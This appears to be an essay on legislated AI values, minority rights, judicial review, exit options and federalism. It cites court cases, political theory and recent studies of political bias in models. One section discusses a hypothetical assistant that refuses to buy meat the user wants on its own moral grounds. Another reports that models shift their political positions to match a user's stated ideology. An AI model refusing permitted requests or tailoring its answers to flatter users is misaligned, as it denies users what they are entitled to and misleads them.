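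A legislature could also attach conditions to funding. Congress gave libraries funds for internet access only if they installed filters against obscene or otherwise illegal material, and the Supreme Court upheld the condition in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), again without a majority opinion. A state might offer grants to schools whose assistants follow an approved list of answers. The state would have more trouble defending a filter against opinions about abortion than one against illegal images.

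The Fifth Circuit notes that citizens who dislike the government's message can criticise it and vote against the officials responsible. This remedy is weakest for a minority that is consistently outvoted. However, the government speech doctrine applies only to free speech claims, so religious parents could still ask for an opt-out from a school's AI assistant.

### When the state regulates a private assistant

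*Llano* is much less helpful to a legislature that wants to control private assistants. Duncan wrote that the First Amendment does protect a person's right to tell the government that "it cannot stop you from receiving a book". Suppose a company lets its assistant explain why many people consider abortion acceptable, and a statute forbids this. The state would then come between a willing source and a reader, as it did in *Lamont*.

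A statute that only adds a sentence to an AI's answers is harder for a user to challenge, because she still receives everything else. The company has a better claim, since the state is making it deliver a message, as West Virginia made its pupils salute the flag. *Planned Parenthood v. Rounds* (2008) is a partial precedent for the state. The Eighth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked South Dakota's script for abortion doctors, partly because the statute defined "human being" in biological terms. A state could use the same reasoning to defend an AI script for users who want medical advice about ending a pregnancy, but the argument would be weaker for a student who wants help with a philosophy essay.

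AI answers differ from library books in several ways, most of which make a law on AI answers more worrying than a library's removal of a book. For example, the Florida student who wanted *On the Road* knew that it was missing, whereas the woman with the dying father would not be able to tell from her list of options that one had been left out.

*Llano* relied on the fact that a disappointed reader could buy the book online or borrow it from a friend, but if a statute covers every assistant, a user cannot get around it by switching to another. A state could reply that people can still find the same information in books and on websites. That may be true of a well-known moral argument, but it is less convincing for advice about a particular person's situation, which nobody has published. And the readers in *Lamont* won even though they could have received their pamphlets by asking for them.

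Proving a loss could be harder with AI, though, because a forbidden answer, unlike a book removed from a library, may never have existed. The Supreme Court has also said that a listener who sues needs "a concrete, specific connection to the speaker". Someone whose assistant answered a question before the law took effect could compare that answer with the later one, but a new user might struggle to show what she had lost.

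Duncan's doubts about accuracy count against the legislature here. If judges can't reliably tell an inaccurate book from one that officials dislike, an agency enforcing a duty of "truth-seeking" will have the same trouble with chatbots. That difficulty is a reason for courts to leave the librarian alone in a library case, but a reason to distrust the regulator when the government regulates someone else's assistant.

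### Whether an AI answer is speech

All of this assumes that AI answers are speech. The main precedent for that view is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court treated selecting and arranging other people's speech as a form of expression. Barthold, who works for the technology policy group TechFreedom, argues that this principle extends easily to AI companies, because they choose the training data, set goals for the model's behaviour and decide what it will refuse to say.

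*Moody* also offers the other side some support, because Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a platform that hands moderation to an AI tool has made an expressive choice. A newspaper editor reads an article before printing it, but nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, and the answer may surprise the company. On this view, the company has built a product that produces words, and the state may regulate it like other products. Barthold replies that books and films are products too.

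In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a boy who killed himself after talking to a chatbot sued the company that made it. The company asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. The judge refused, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", but allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive information. The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed either point.

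The users' right may be the stronger basis for protecting AI answers. Barthold argues that people who distrust technology companies can set the companies' rights aside, because the citizen's freedom to encounter an idea and judge it for herself is at stake. He also asks readers to imagine their enemies running the government that controls AI answers, which is close to asking whether a majority would accept its opponents' version of the same law. But the older cases protected access to another person's speech. If an AI answer is nobody's speech, a court would have to extend the right to cover it.

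xAI's suit against Colorado might have tested these questions, but the state repealed the law first. The company's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI nudification is now before the Eighth Circuit. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable. Minnesota's law imposes strict liability, so the state does not have to prove that the company knew about an image or was careless.

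Supporters of the law can argue that a fake nude injures the person in it whatever the company knew, and that the company is best placed to prevent it. Opponents can argue that strict liability makes companies block lawful material to be safe. That danger would be greater for a law on contested questions. If a state fined a company $500,000 for each forbidden answer about abortion, and its assistant gave one such answer per million conversations, the company would owe an average of $5 million in fines for every ten million conversations. It might stop the assistant from discussing abortion altogether.

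The reasoning in the Minnesota case will therefore matter more than who wins. A ruling that states may ban fake nudes because of the harm they cause would not weaken protection for AI answers about abortion. But if the court decided that nothing an AI system produces is speech, the First Amendment would do far less to stop a legislature from dictating those answers.

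## Should courts be able to overrule a majority on AI values?

If a court struck down a law on what AI assistants say about abortion, a few unelected judges would override a decision by elected representatives. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel called this problem the "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). When the Supreme Court declares a statute unconstitutional, he wrote, it thwarts the representatives of "the actual people of the here and now". Bickel knew that interest groups distort what legislatures do. But Friedman and Lemos point out in *Dysfunction, Deference, and Judicial Review* that he still trusted elections to connect legislators to a majority of voters.

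A counter-majoritarian limit is any rule or institution that can stop a majority from getting its way. The best-known example is judicial review, the power of courts to test laws against a constitution or bill of rights. Bickel looked for a role that would justify keeping judicial review, and many scholars have followed him. Chemerinsky (2012), in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, calls this search "misguided and impossible".

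When a court strikes down a law on AI answers, the decision goes back to the companies, whose managers nobody elected either. This differs from striking down a ban on abortion, which leaves the decision to individual women. A supporter of legislated AI values could fairly complain that judges had taken power from voters and given it to Google or xAI. An opponent could reply that companies may give different answers, while the statute allows only one.

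### Why courts might protect minorities better

In the fourth footnote of the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *United States v. Carolene Products*, Justice Harlan Stone suggested that "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities" might disable the political processes that ordinarily protect minorities. Jeremy Waldron takes "insular" to mean that a group shares too few interests with others to build coalitions. John Hart Ely developed the footnote into a theory in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He wanted courts to protect such groups, and also to stop those in power from closing off the ways voters could replace them. Ely's theory partly avoids Bickel's difficulty, because courts step in only where democracy has already failed.

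Jehovah's Witnesses could probably use this argument against a rule requiring assistants to call religious refusals of blood transfusions irrational. The woman who lost the vote on the abortion statement probably couldn't, because millions of people agree with her and politicians compete for their support. She would have a better case if the law made assistants praise the governing party's policies. A majority that did this would be using the law to protect itself from the next election, which is Ely's other worry.

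Ronald Dworkin goes further in *Freedom's Law* (1996), arguing that majority rule has authority only when each citizen can expect the others to treat her as an equal. Waldron illustrates the point with terrorists who vote on a captive's fate. Letting the captive vote too would not make the decision legitimate. Dworkin argued that a court does not damage democracy by striking down a statute that denies someone equal status. He accepted that a court that gets this wrong does damage democracy, but no more than a legislature that makes the same mistake.

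Dworkin's argument also fits the transfusion rule better than it fits the abortion statement. A law that makes a Jehovah's Witness's own assistant call her irrational comes close to official contempt. A woman who hears the abortion statement learns that the majority disagrees with her, and citizens can disagree while still respecting one another.

### The case against judicial review

Waldron replies that many democracies already meet Dworkin's condition if it requires only that citizens take one another's rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what they are. Requiring citizens to hold the correct view of those rights would mean that no political system could ever be legitimate.

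One of Waldron's two main arguments against letting courts have the last word is that they don't reliably produce better results. American courts struck down about 170 labour statutes between 1880 and 1935, while the British Parliament legalised homosexual conduct and abolished capital punishment in the 1960s without any court ordering it to. Judges also have to spend much of their time on texts and precedents instead of the moral question. This is already happening in litigation over AI, where American judges have been asking whether a language model's words count as speech rather than whether a majority should decide what people hear about abortion.

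The second argument is about fairness. Judges disagree about rights too, and they settle their disagreements by majority vote, so five judges on a court of nine can decide a case. Waldron thinks it is insulting to tell citizens that those five votes count for more than the votes of the representatives they elected.

*In Defense of Judicial Review* objects that uncertainty about results isn't enough to support Waldron's conclusion, and that he would need to show that the loss of democratic legitimacy outweighs any gain in better decisions. A defender of judicial review could add that some mistakes are worse than others, which is why criminal courts would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. If a court wrongly strikes down a law on AI answers, users get whatever the companies choose, whereas wrongly upholding it may leave a minority with no other answer available. But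 wrongly striking down the law is the worse mistake if it forbids companies to slant answers secretly, because minorities would then be less protected.

Waldron's argument also gives less support to legislated AI values than it seems to. He defends legislatures as the right place to settle disagreements that a society must resolve before it can act. He says other disagreements need no common settlement, such as those over transubstantiation, the meaning of *Hamlet* and the value of a contemplative life. A state needs one law on when doctors may perform abortions, but it doesn't need one answer to whether abortion is wrong, because different AI assistants can give different answers. Someone can therefore accept all of Waldron's arguments against judges and still think that the legislature should not settle that question.

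### Whether Waldron's conditions hold for AI laws

Waldron's case depends on four assumptions: the society has a representative legislature that works reasonably well, its courts also work reasonably well, most people care about individual and minority rights, and they disagree, mostly in good faith, about what those rights are.

The assumption that legislatures represent majorities is doubtful in many American states, where most chatbot bills originate. Friedman and Lemos cite research showing that, between 1968 and 2016, the party with fewer votes won control of a state senate 146 times and of a state house 121 times. Electoral districts can also turn a narrow majority of votes into 65% or more of the seats. Legislators with such large margins have less reason to listen to anyone else, and they often pass laws more extreme than their own voters want. A one-sided vote on an AI bill may therefore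 be weak evidence of public opinion, and a court that strikes down a law most voters oppose isn't overruling a majority.

Friedman and Lemos warn that polarisation is spreading to the courts too, and they don't conclude that judges should be more aggressive. Waldron, who calls American redistricting "disgraceful", also denies that a bad legislature automatically justifies judicial review. He would first ask whether people can reform the legislature, and whether relying on judges would make reform harder. Legislators who expect a court to remove the worst parts of an AI bill may write it less carefully.

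Waldron's assumptions about rights and good faith seem to hold for abortion, one of his examples. But legislators acting in good faith can still pass an unfair law, because they can mistake their own outlook for neutrality.

Waldron's assumptions are less likely to hold for the transfusion rule if it passed because most people held the Witnesses in contempt. His argument would then fail, as he accepts, but judges could help only if they were less prejudiced than legislators, or better protected from public anger when they acted on sympathy for the Witnesses. The Witnesses can't count on either, since the Supreme Court at first upheld the compulsory flag salute.

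### How long courts hold out

Even sympathetic judges may not resist a determined majority for long. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Decision-Making in a Democracy*, tested the belief that the Supreme Court protects minorities from national majorities. The court had struck down 86 provisions of federal law in 78 cases over 167 years. Dahl focused on the 38 cases where the court ruled within four years of a law's enactment, when the majority that passed it was probably still in power. In 23 of them, the policy was important to that majority, and Congress and the president eventually got their way in 17 of those 23.

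The longest fight was over child labour. Congress banned it in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four in 1918. Congress then tried a tax, which the court rejected in 1922. The court did not uphold a ban until 1941.

Dahl attributed this to presidents choosing justices who share their views. A new justice had joined the court every 22 months on average. At that rate, five new justices, enough for a majority, would arrive in about nine years, and fewer could shift the majority on a divided court. He also doubted that the court had used its power mainly to protect the weak. By 1957 it had never struck down a federal law under the First Amendment (it first did so in 1965, in *Lamont*, the case about communist mail). In about 15 cases it had protected privileged groups, such as slaveholders, white people and employers, at the expense of weaker ones.

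Despite these findings, courts can still help people who object to an AI law. Dahl studied federal statutes, and thought the Supreme Court was most effective when it set limits for state governments and officials. It might therefore stop one state's law on AI answers even if it would eventually give way to Congress. A delay is also useful, because a majority may lose interest or power in nine years, which is more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

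Newer work questions whether Dahl's account still applies. *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court* (2022) calls his view "no longer defensible". Highsmith, Sen and Thelen, in *Off-Balance*, argue that lasting features of American courts, including their unusually strong powers of review, favour conservative outcomes. If that also holds for cases about AI values, an outvoted Catholic in a liberal state could expect more help from judges than an outvoted progressive in a conservative one.

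### Letting the legislature have the last word

Waldron argues against strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute that violates rights. Under weak review, courts can say that a statute violates rights but must still apply it. British judges do this with a "declaration of incompatibility", which allows a minister to use a fast-track procedure to amend the law.

Canada combines judicial review with a legislative override. Its courts can refuse to apply a law that violates the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, unless the legislature has declared that the law operates "notwithstanding" certain rights, including religious freedom and equality. Each declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. In 2006 Waldron counted Canada as a case of strong judicial review anyway, because legislatures rarely used the notwithstanding clause. He also thought the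 clause misdescribes most disputes, because a legislature that uses it appears to be overriding rights when it may only disagree with judges about what those rights mean.

Quebec has since shown how far the clause can shield a law from the courts. In 2019 it banned some public employees from wearing religious symbols such as headscarves, in a law known as Bill 21, and invoked the clause before any court could rule. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, argues that the law would have failed without the clause because it so plainly targeted religious minorities. On 27 November 2026 Canada's highest court largely upheld the law in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)*. It also accepted the use of the clause in advance, according to CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). Hartery (2026) explains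 in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding* that the only violation the court found concerned members of the legislature, because the clause doesn't apply to the democratic rights at stake there.

The court also confirmed that judges can issue declarations when a legislature has used the clause, according to Mach (2026), in *SCC rules Quebec’s Bill 21 is valid, legislatures face few limits*. Lawyers expect this to encourage more challenges, and in March 2027 the court will hear an appeal from Saskatchewan about such declarations. But a declaration doesn't let a teacher wear her headscarf to work unless it embarrasses the majority into changing the law.

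### One AI law under three systems

Suppose the transfusion rule passes, a Jehovah's Witness challenges it, and the judges agree that it violates her rights.

Under strong review, the court refuses to apply the rule, and companies can go back to their own answers. The legislature can try again with a narrower law, such as one requiring assistants to explain the medical risks of refusing blood. This is the best system for the Witness, provided that somebody can afford to sue and continue until the court rules. Colorado's dispute with xAI led to a change in the law without a court ruling.

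A British or New Zealand court, using weak review, would first look for a reading of the rule that respects her rights. It might decide that "irrational" means only "medically dangerous". If the wording is too clear for that, a British court can declare the rule incompatible with her rights, but assistants must keep calling her irrational until the legislature acts. A Canadian court could refuse to apply the rule, unless the legislature had invoked the notwithstanding clause.

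With no review, she can only campaign for repeal. She has few natural allies on blood transfusions, so she may wait a long time.

Weak review adds publicity, which matters more for some AI laws than for others. It would add little for the Witness, who already knows what her assistant says about her. But if a law made assistants leave assisted dying off a list of options, a declaration could alert users to an omission they could not see on the screen. Weak review also suits the abortion statement, because the losing side is large enough to make legislators reconsider. It is least useful to a small group that the majority is happy to offend. That is a reason to give courts the stronger power over laws that single out such a group, and to rely on declarations for other disputes about AI answers. Judges would probably have to decide which laws single out such a group, so Bickel's difficulty would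 remain, though on a smaller scale.

### Building minority rights into the model

Another proposal is to build the protection into the AI system. Nicholas Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), compares AI models to judges, since both apply past examples and general principles to new cases. He calls models "majoritarian machines" because by default they reproduce the most common view in their training data. Public participation doesn't necessarily solve this. When Anthropic invited members of the public to help write principles for a model, the final list contained the principles that most participants supported and left out minority views.

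But the majority in a model's training data may differ from the majority of voters. Masley expects that models would become more conservative if the public voted on their values. If he is right, the model's default may already match the views of someone who loses a vote in a conservative state.

Caputo's remedy comes from Dworkin, who thought that judges should mostly respect majority opinion, but much less when serious constitutional rights are at stake. Caputo proposes "meta-principles", higher-ranking rules that tell a model how to choose when its other principles conflict, including protection for minority rights. An assistant that normally gives the mainstream medical view might recognise that a question concerns a religious practice and explain the believers' reasons fairly. Caputo admits that it isn't clear how to build such rules into a model. Developers could add them to the existing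 list of principles and mark them as special, but he says that researchers would need to test how to make a model put them first.

The model would then have to judge in each conversation whether a minority right was at stake and how much it mattered. A court hears both sides and publishes its reasons, and the loser can usually appeal. A user who thinks an assistant has misjudged her rights has no comparable procedure. The higher authority would be the company, which currently writes the principles. Waldron's objection to unelected judges would apply even more strongly to this arrangement. Caputo would involve the public by asking people to decide sample cases, which would guide the model much as precedents guide a court. But somebody would have to choose the cases and the people, and the majority could outvote a minority there too.

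Meta-principles also could not protect anyone from a statute. If the law requires the abortion statement, a company whose model withheld it for the sake of dissenters would be breaking the law, and few people would want AI systems to decide which laws to obey. The principles would work only where the law left developers some freedom, or where the legislature adopted them itself. The legislature could require every assistant to describe minority beliefs fairly, and let users complain when one didn't to a court, where human judges would decide what "fairly" meant.

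## Can dissenters protect themselves by choosing or adjusting their AI?

A user who dislikes her assistant's answers doesn't need to go to court if she can easily get different answers elsewhere. Social scientists call this "exit", meaning escaping a rule or product by moving to another provider, setting or jurisdiction. Exit is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and it can help someone whose objection few others share. But it works only if the law still lets her use an assistant that answers differently.

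### An assistant that won't buy meat

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask when the people who choose an AI system's values coerce its users. They imagine a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat because of its moral rules. If the user can readily buy the meat herself, or get another assistant to do it, nobody has coerced her, just as a supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce its customers. It would be different if the assistant were "the de facto or de jure standard" for shopping, so that she could get meat only with great difficulty.

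Suppose ten companies sell shopping assistants with different values. If a user's assistant refuses to buy meat, she switches to one that will, and the refusal delays her by a few minutes.

Suppose one assistant has nearly the whole market, most shops accept orders only through it, and it refuses to buy meat. A dissenter who wants meat might have to drive an hour to a butcher. The company that wrote the assistant's rules then has coercive power over her, although no law requires anyone to use its product. But a rival could win her as a customer by offering to buy meat, and a regulator could make shops accept the rival's orders.

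Finally, suppose a statute forbids every assistant to buy meat. A dissenter who wants meat can't get it by switching assistants, but she can still go to the butcher herself. Under Steingrüber and Baum's test, the statute therefore might not coerce her as long as people commonly shop in person. If shops later stop serving people who come without an assistant, the same statute will become coercive.

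Steingrüber and Baum propose ensuring that several differently aligned AI systems are available for every purpose. This remedy works better against companies than against legislatures. A government can impose it on companies by breaking up a monopoly, but if a legislature wants every AI system to give the same answer, only the legislature itself or a court can restrain it. The remedy also weakens one argument for legislated AI values, since there is less need for a public vote to legitimise an assistant's values if anyone who dislikes them can switch to another assistant.

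The test fits actions better than answers. A woman who hears the same statement about abortion from every assistant can still ask a friend or read a book, so "coercion" may be too strong a word. The test also assumes that she notices the problem, and she may not if her assistant has left out an option without telling her.

### Five routes

| Route | Who can use it | What it costs | How far it changes answers | Could a statute forbid it? |
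|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another provider | Anyone free to choose an assistant | Often nothing, apart from losing saved history | Modestly on many political questions | It could make switching useless by binding every provider |
| Custom instructions | Anyone who knows what to ask for | A few minutes | Potentially a lot | Yes, by making the required answer override them |
| A community's own model | Groups with money and skilled members | Little for users, more for the builders | Potentially a lot | Yes, unless the law exempts it |
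| An open-weight model at home | People with a good computer and some skill | The computer, and weaker answers | Potentially a lot | It could ban distribution, but private use is hard to police |
| A service based abroad | Most people with internet access | Perhaps a subscription and some privacy | Depends on the provider and its government | It could order blocking, which some users would evade |

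### Switching providers

Users can punish a company quickly. In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon, hours after the government blacklisted its rival Anthropic for refusing similar terms. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew 775% that day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic's app reached the top of the store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

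No single AI assistant is the standard for everyone. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reports that by the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market for AI assistants, Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude had 10.3%. The boycott can explain only part of ChatGPT's decline, which began in September 2025, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*.

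An assistant can still be the standard for a particular person. EMARKETER notes that ChatGPT's rivals can build assistants into their own search engines, office software and operating systems. Employees often have to use whichever assistant their employer has chosen. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that JPMorgan removed its Hong Kong staff's access to Claude.

Switching assistants may also help less than a dissenter hopes. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study in which people judged AI answers, found that liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model tested except Grok, which leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. Fewer mainstream assistants therefore suit a conservative Catholic than a secular progressive. The Orthodox Jew's view of abortion doesn't fit on a liberal-conservative scale, so she may find that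 none suits her.

### Instructions and personalization

A paragraph of instructions can change an AI's political answers far more than switching to another model does. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, 2026) asked seven leading models to agree or disagree with 70 political statements. They repeated the test with 12 personas, such as a "hardline social authoritarian", each described in 70 to 250 words. Across 63,700 answers, whether a model was given a persona, and which one, accounted for about 88% of the variation on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either.

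These percentages partly reflect the design, since Bućan and colleagues chose personas from opposite ends of politics. In an earlier audit they cite, which kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire, the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation. So the choice of model may matter a good deal to people who give no instructions. The models also had to pick one of five labels, such as "strongly agree", and their picks are little evidence of whether a model could explain Catholic teaching well.

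The researchers put the personas in the system instructions, so a legislature could use the same method by ordering companies to add a system instruction that overrides the user's instructions.

Personalization goes further by adapting an assistant to each user, based on preferences she states or the system infers. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) make the case for it in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. They compare choosing among existing models to buying a suit off the rack, which works well for people of average build, and personalization to tailoring, which can fit anyone. A dissenting group too small to attract a company could therefore still get suitable answers. They also complain that developers have typically aligned models using feedback from fewer than 100 people, which they call the "tyranny of the crowdworker".

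A company that adapts an assistant to each user has to collect personal information, and may sort people into crude categories or reinforce their biases. Minorities may also have to do most of the work of correcting an assistant, because the default suits them least.

Kirk and colleagues propose three layers of control. The law forbids the worst content, such as incitement to genocide. Each company then sets its own limits, and might allow far-left and far-right assistants or only moderate ones. Users can choose whatever remains. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, states that nobody may use a lower layer to override a higher one.

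This arrangement protects dissenters only if the legislature imposes few requirements of its own. If it legally requires the abortion statement, no personal setting can remove it. Kirk and colleagues have severe harms in mind, whereas the tyranny objection concerns a legislature that regulates more than those. But a legislature could also help dissenters by requiring companies to let users change how an assistant handles contested questions.

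AI models personalize some answers without being asked. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics and found that their positions shifted with the user's vocabulary, assumptions and stated ideology. Someone who writes "unborn child" might therefore get a different answer from someone who writes "fetus". This could help dissenters who never change their settings. It would be less welcome to a sixteen-year-old who has begun to doubt her parents' faith but still uses its vocabulary, because the model might answer her as if she were a believer.

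### Models that communities own

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, want communities themselves to control the values of AI systems. They think minorities gain little power from being invited to contribute to a company's model. For instance, members of the public chose principles for Anthropic, but the company used only one of them in its later models.

A community would start with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers learned in training so that anyone can download and modify it. The community would then train a small add-on that stores only the changes it wants to make to the original. This takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model.

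Peter and Devlin's main example is a video game whose characters belong to real communities. Each community trains an add-on that controls how its characters talk, licenses it to the studio, and can withdraw it if the story becomes insulting. Members who disagree with their community's version can train another, which would suit the Protestants who reject the standard "Protestant answer".

They take almost the opposite view of chatbots that advise voters. They fear that citizens would end up in echo chambers if every party trained its own, so they prefer a single system that presents a range of views under some central oversight. A Jehovah's Witness assistant falls between a game character and a voting adviser, because it would represent the faith but might also advise a patient about a blood transfusion. The community has a strong case for controlling how the assistant explains doctrine,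 but a much weaker one for controlling what it tells a patient whose life depends on the medical facts.

Peter and Devlin admit that many communities lack the time, money or expertise to train an add-on, and suggest that universities or public funds could provide the tools. Without such help, a community's model will reflect the views of whoever can pay for it. For example, Gab, a far-right social media platform, wanted to train a "Christian LLM" (Kirk et al., 2023), but many Christians would not recognise their faith in it.

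Dissenters who disagree with the values a company gives its assistant could use a community-owned one instead, but they would still need an exemption from a statute that covers every assistant.

### Running a model at home or using one abroad

An open-weight model on a private computer is the hardest of the five routes to close. A model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 10 gigabytes if each is stored in four bits, which a good laptop can hold. No company sees the user's questions. A legislature could forbid websites to distribute models that don't give the required answers, but it couldn't easily find the copies that people already have. American courts might also be reluctant to let a legislature punish private use, given what the Supreme Court said about reading at home in *Stanley v. Georgia*.

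But models this small are less capable than the best commercial ones, and many people wouldn't know how to install them. Dissenters without technical skills might be unable to escape a law that a programmer could get around in an evening.

The grandmother could more easily use a foreign service, which may need only a web browser. A national government could order internet providers to block the service or app stores to remove its app, though a single American state would probably find this harder. A user who escapes her own legislature's restrictions may also run into another country's. Bućan and colleagues, for example, cite evidence that Chinese models censor questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. But the foreign restrictions may concern subjects she never asks about, and using a foreign service is much easier than moving to another jurisdiction.

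### Does exit isolate groups from one another?

If everyone chooses an assistant that suits their politics, people with different politics may stop hearing the same facts. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The sorting was far from complete, since over a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning bot.

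Sorting could also make the assistants more different from one another. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. About 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

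Törnberg and colleagues then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. The paired models gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new, politically divisive questions, depending on the type of model. If each company trains its model mainly on feedback from its own users, a small initial difference between models could attract different audiences, whose feedback would then enlarge it.

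The researchers were warning about what could happen, not measuring the present market. They deliberately exaggerated the political split between the audiences and did not test whether users would respond to the differences that training produced. When they simulated the whole cycle, the models drifted further apart only under some conditions.

Törnberg and colleagues propose pooling feedback from all users as a remedy. In a small test, complete pooling cut the disagreement between two models from 31.9% of questions to 3.8%. But pooling brings back the problem that drove dissenters to leave. A sect with 1% of the users would supply about 1% of the feedback, so every assistant would learn mostly from people outside the sect. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must then decide when to protect minority claims against majority preferences.

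Dissenters are probably better off somewhat isolated than without any assistant that takes their views seriously. An assistant that is open about its point of view can also explain the other side's reasons fairly, and users can consult more than one assistant.

### Leaving instead of protesting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted exit, which means leaving an organisation, with voice, which means trying to change it by complaining, campaigning or voting. He worried that easy exit could weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. For example, when the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the state schools lose the people who would have fought hardest to improve them.

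The same could happen with an AI law. A Jehovah's Witness who can program might run a model at home and lose interest in repealing the rule about blood transfusions. Other Witnesses would still have to live with the rule, without one of their most capable campaigners. A legislature that wanted to keep the rule might tolerate home models for this reason.

Exit and voice can also reinforce each other, as Hirschman recognised. The people who deleted ChatGPT in February also left bad reviews, and some organised a campaign called QuitGPT. According to Pearl, the campaign says on its website that 4 million people have joined, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the Pentagon deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

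But this pressure works on companies because they lose revenue when customers leave. A legislature loses nothing when a voter changes her assistant, since she still lives in the state and pays its taxes. Leaving an AI product therefore gives her almost no influence over the law, and she still needs voice to change it. However, a persistent minority may lose little by giving up on voice, because it would have lost the vote anyway.

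### People who never change a setting

All five routes require people to act, and people tend to keep default settings. It is unclear how many users write custom instructions, but a right to change the answers will do little for people who never use it.

A legislature could require companies to ask users how the assistant should answer contested questions, instead of setting a default. The first time a user raised such a question, she could choose to hear several opposing views, the answer of a tradition she names, or the facts alone, with no option preselected. She would name the tradition in her own words, so the majority could not leave a small sect off the list. She could skip the choice or change it later, and the company would not need to keep a record of her religion.

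This would also spread the work that Kirk and colleagues fear will fall on minorities. Under an ordinary default, the Orthodox Jew has to find the setting and explain what she wants, while most of her neighbours do nothing. If the assistant asks everyone, her neighbours have to choose too.

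## Do federalism and differences between countries protect minorities?

Federalism protects a minority that is large enough to win votes in at least one state or region. It does little for a small group that loses everywhere, and can leave that group to face a hostile local majority without outside help. Americans have argued about this since the country's founding. Madison thought minorities were safer under national rules, while defenders of local government think people are better off when each community makes laws that suit it.

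### Madison's large republic

Madison argued in *The Federalist 10* that a large republic contains more parties and interests than a small one. A national majority therefore has to combine groups that want different things and are less likely to share a motive for oppressing others. Even if they did, they would find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. He thought a religious sect might become a political faction in part of the country, but the variety of sects elsewhere would stop it from controlling the national government.

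Suppose a church that despises Jehovah's Witnesses has 60% of the voters in one of ten states with equal numbers of voters, and 5% in each of the others. It can pass a rule in that state requiring AI assistants to say that refusing a blood transfusion on religious grounds is irrational, but it has only 10.5% of the vote nationally.

Madison's point about variety still holds for a regional prejudice like this one. It is weaker for abortion, on which Americans already divide into two national camps. His point about coordination applies less today, because a party's supporters in fifty states can now organise quickly. Idaho's legislators, for example, took much of the wording of their chatbot bill from a presidential order. If an oppressive majority wins nationally, dissenters can't escape it by moving to another state.

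### Who gains from local rules

In *Why States Rather Than a Single Consolidated Nation*, the legal scholar Michael McConnell (2024) illustrates the case for local rules with two states of 100 people each. In State A, 70 people want to ban sports betting, and in State B, 40 do. A national vote would ban it, pleasing 110 people and displeasing 90. If each state voted separately, only State A would ban it, pleasing 130 and displeasing 70.

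The same numbers could describe a law that makes every assistant tell users that an abortion ends a human life.

| Group | One national vote | Separate state votes |
|---|---|---|
| 70 supporters in State A | Win | Win |
| 30 opponents in State A | Lose | Lose |
| 40 supporters in State B | Win | Lose |
| 60 opponents in State B | Lose | Win |

Opponents of the statement are a minority nationally but a majority in State B, so the 60 opponents there gain from separate votes. The 30 opponents in State A gain nothing, and the 40 supporters in State B go from the winning side to being a minority. On a yes-or-no rule, separate votes never please fewer people than one national vote, because the larger side in each state gets what it wants.

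But a system that pleases more people can still allow tyranny. Suppose 55 people in State A and 25 in State B support the rule about blood transfusions. A national vote would reject it by 120 to 80. Separate votes would please 130 people, ten more than the national vote, but State A would adopt the rule. Its Jehovah's Witnesses would then have to live under a law that most of the country opposes. McConnell allows for cases like this by making an exception for "compelling arguments from justice".

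Even if Congress voted the rule down, State A could still pass it. To protect the Witnesses, Congress would have to use preemption, which means overriding state or local law with national law.

### Moving to a state with better laws

McConnell adds that even more people would be satisfied if some of them moved. This idea comes from the economist Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Tiebout argued that people reveal what they want from public services when they choose where to live, or, as CSISS's *Charles M. Tiebout* puts it, by "voting with their feet". He was answering economists who thought no market-like process could reveal these preferences.

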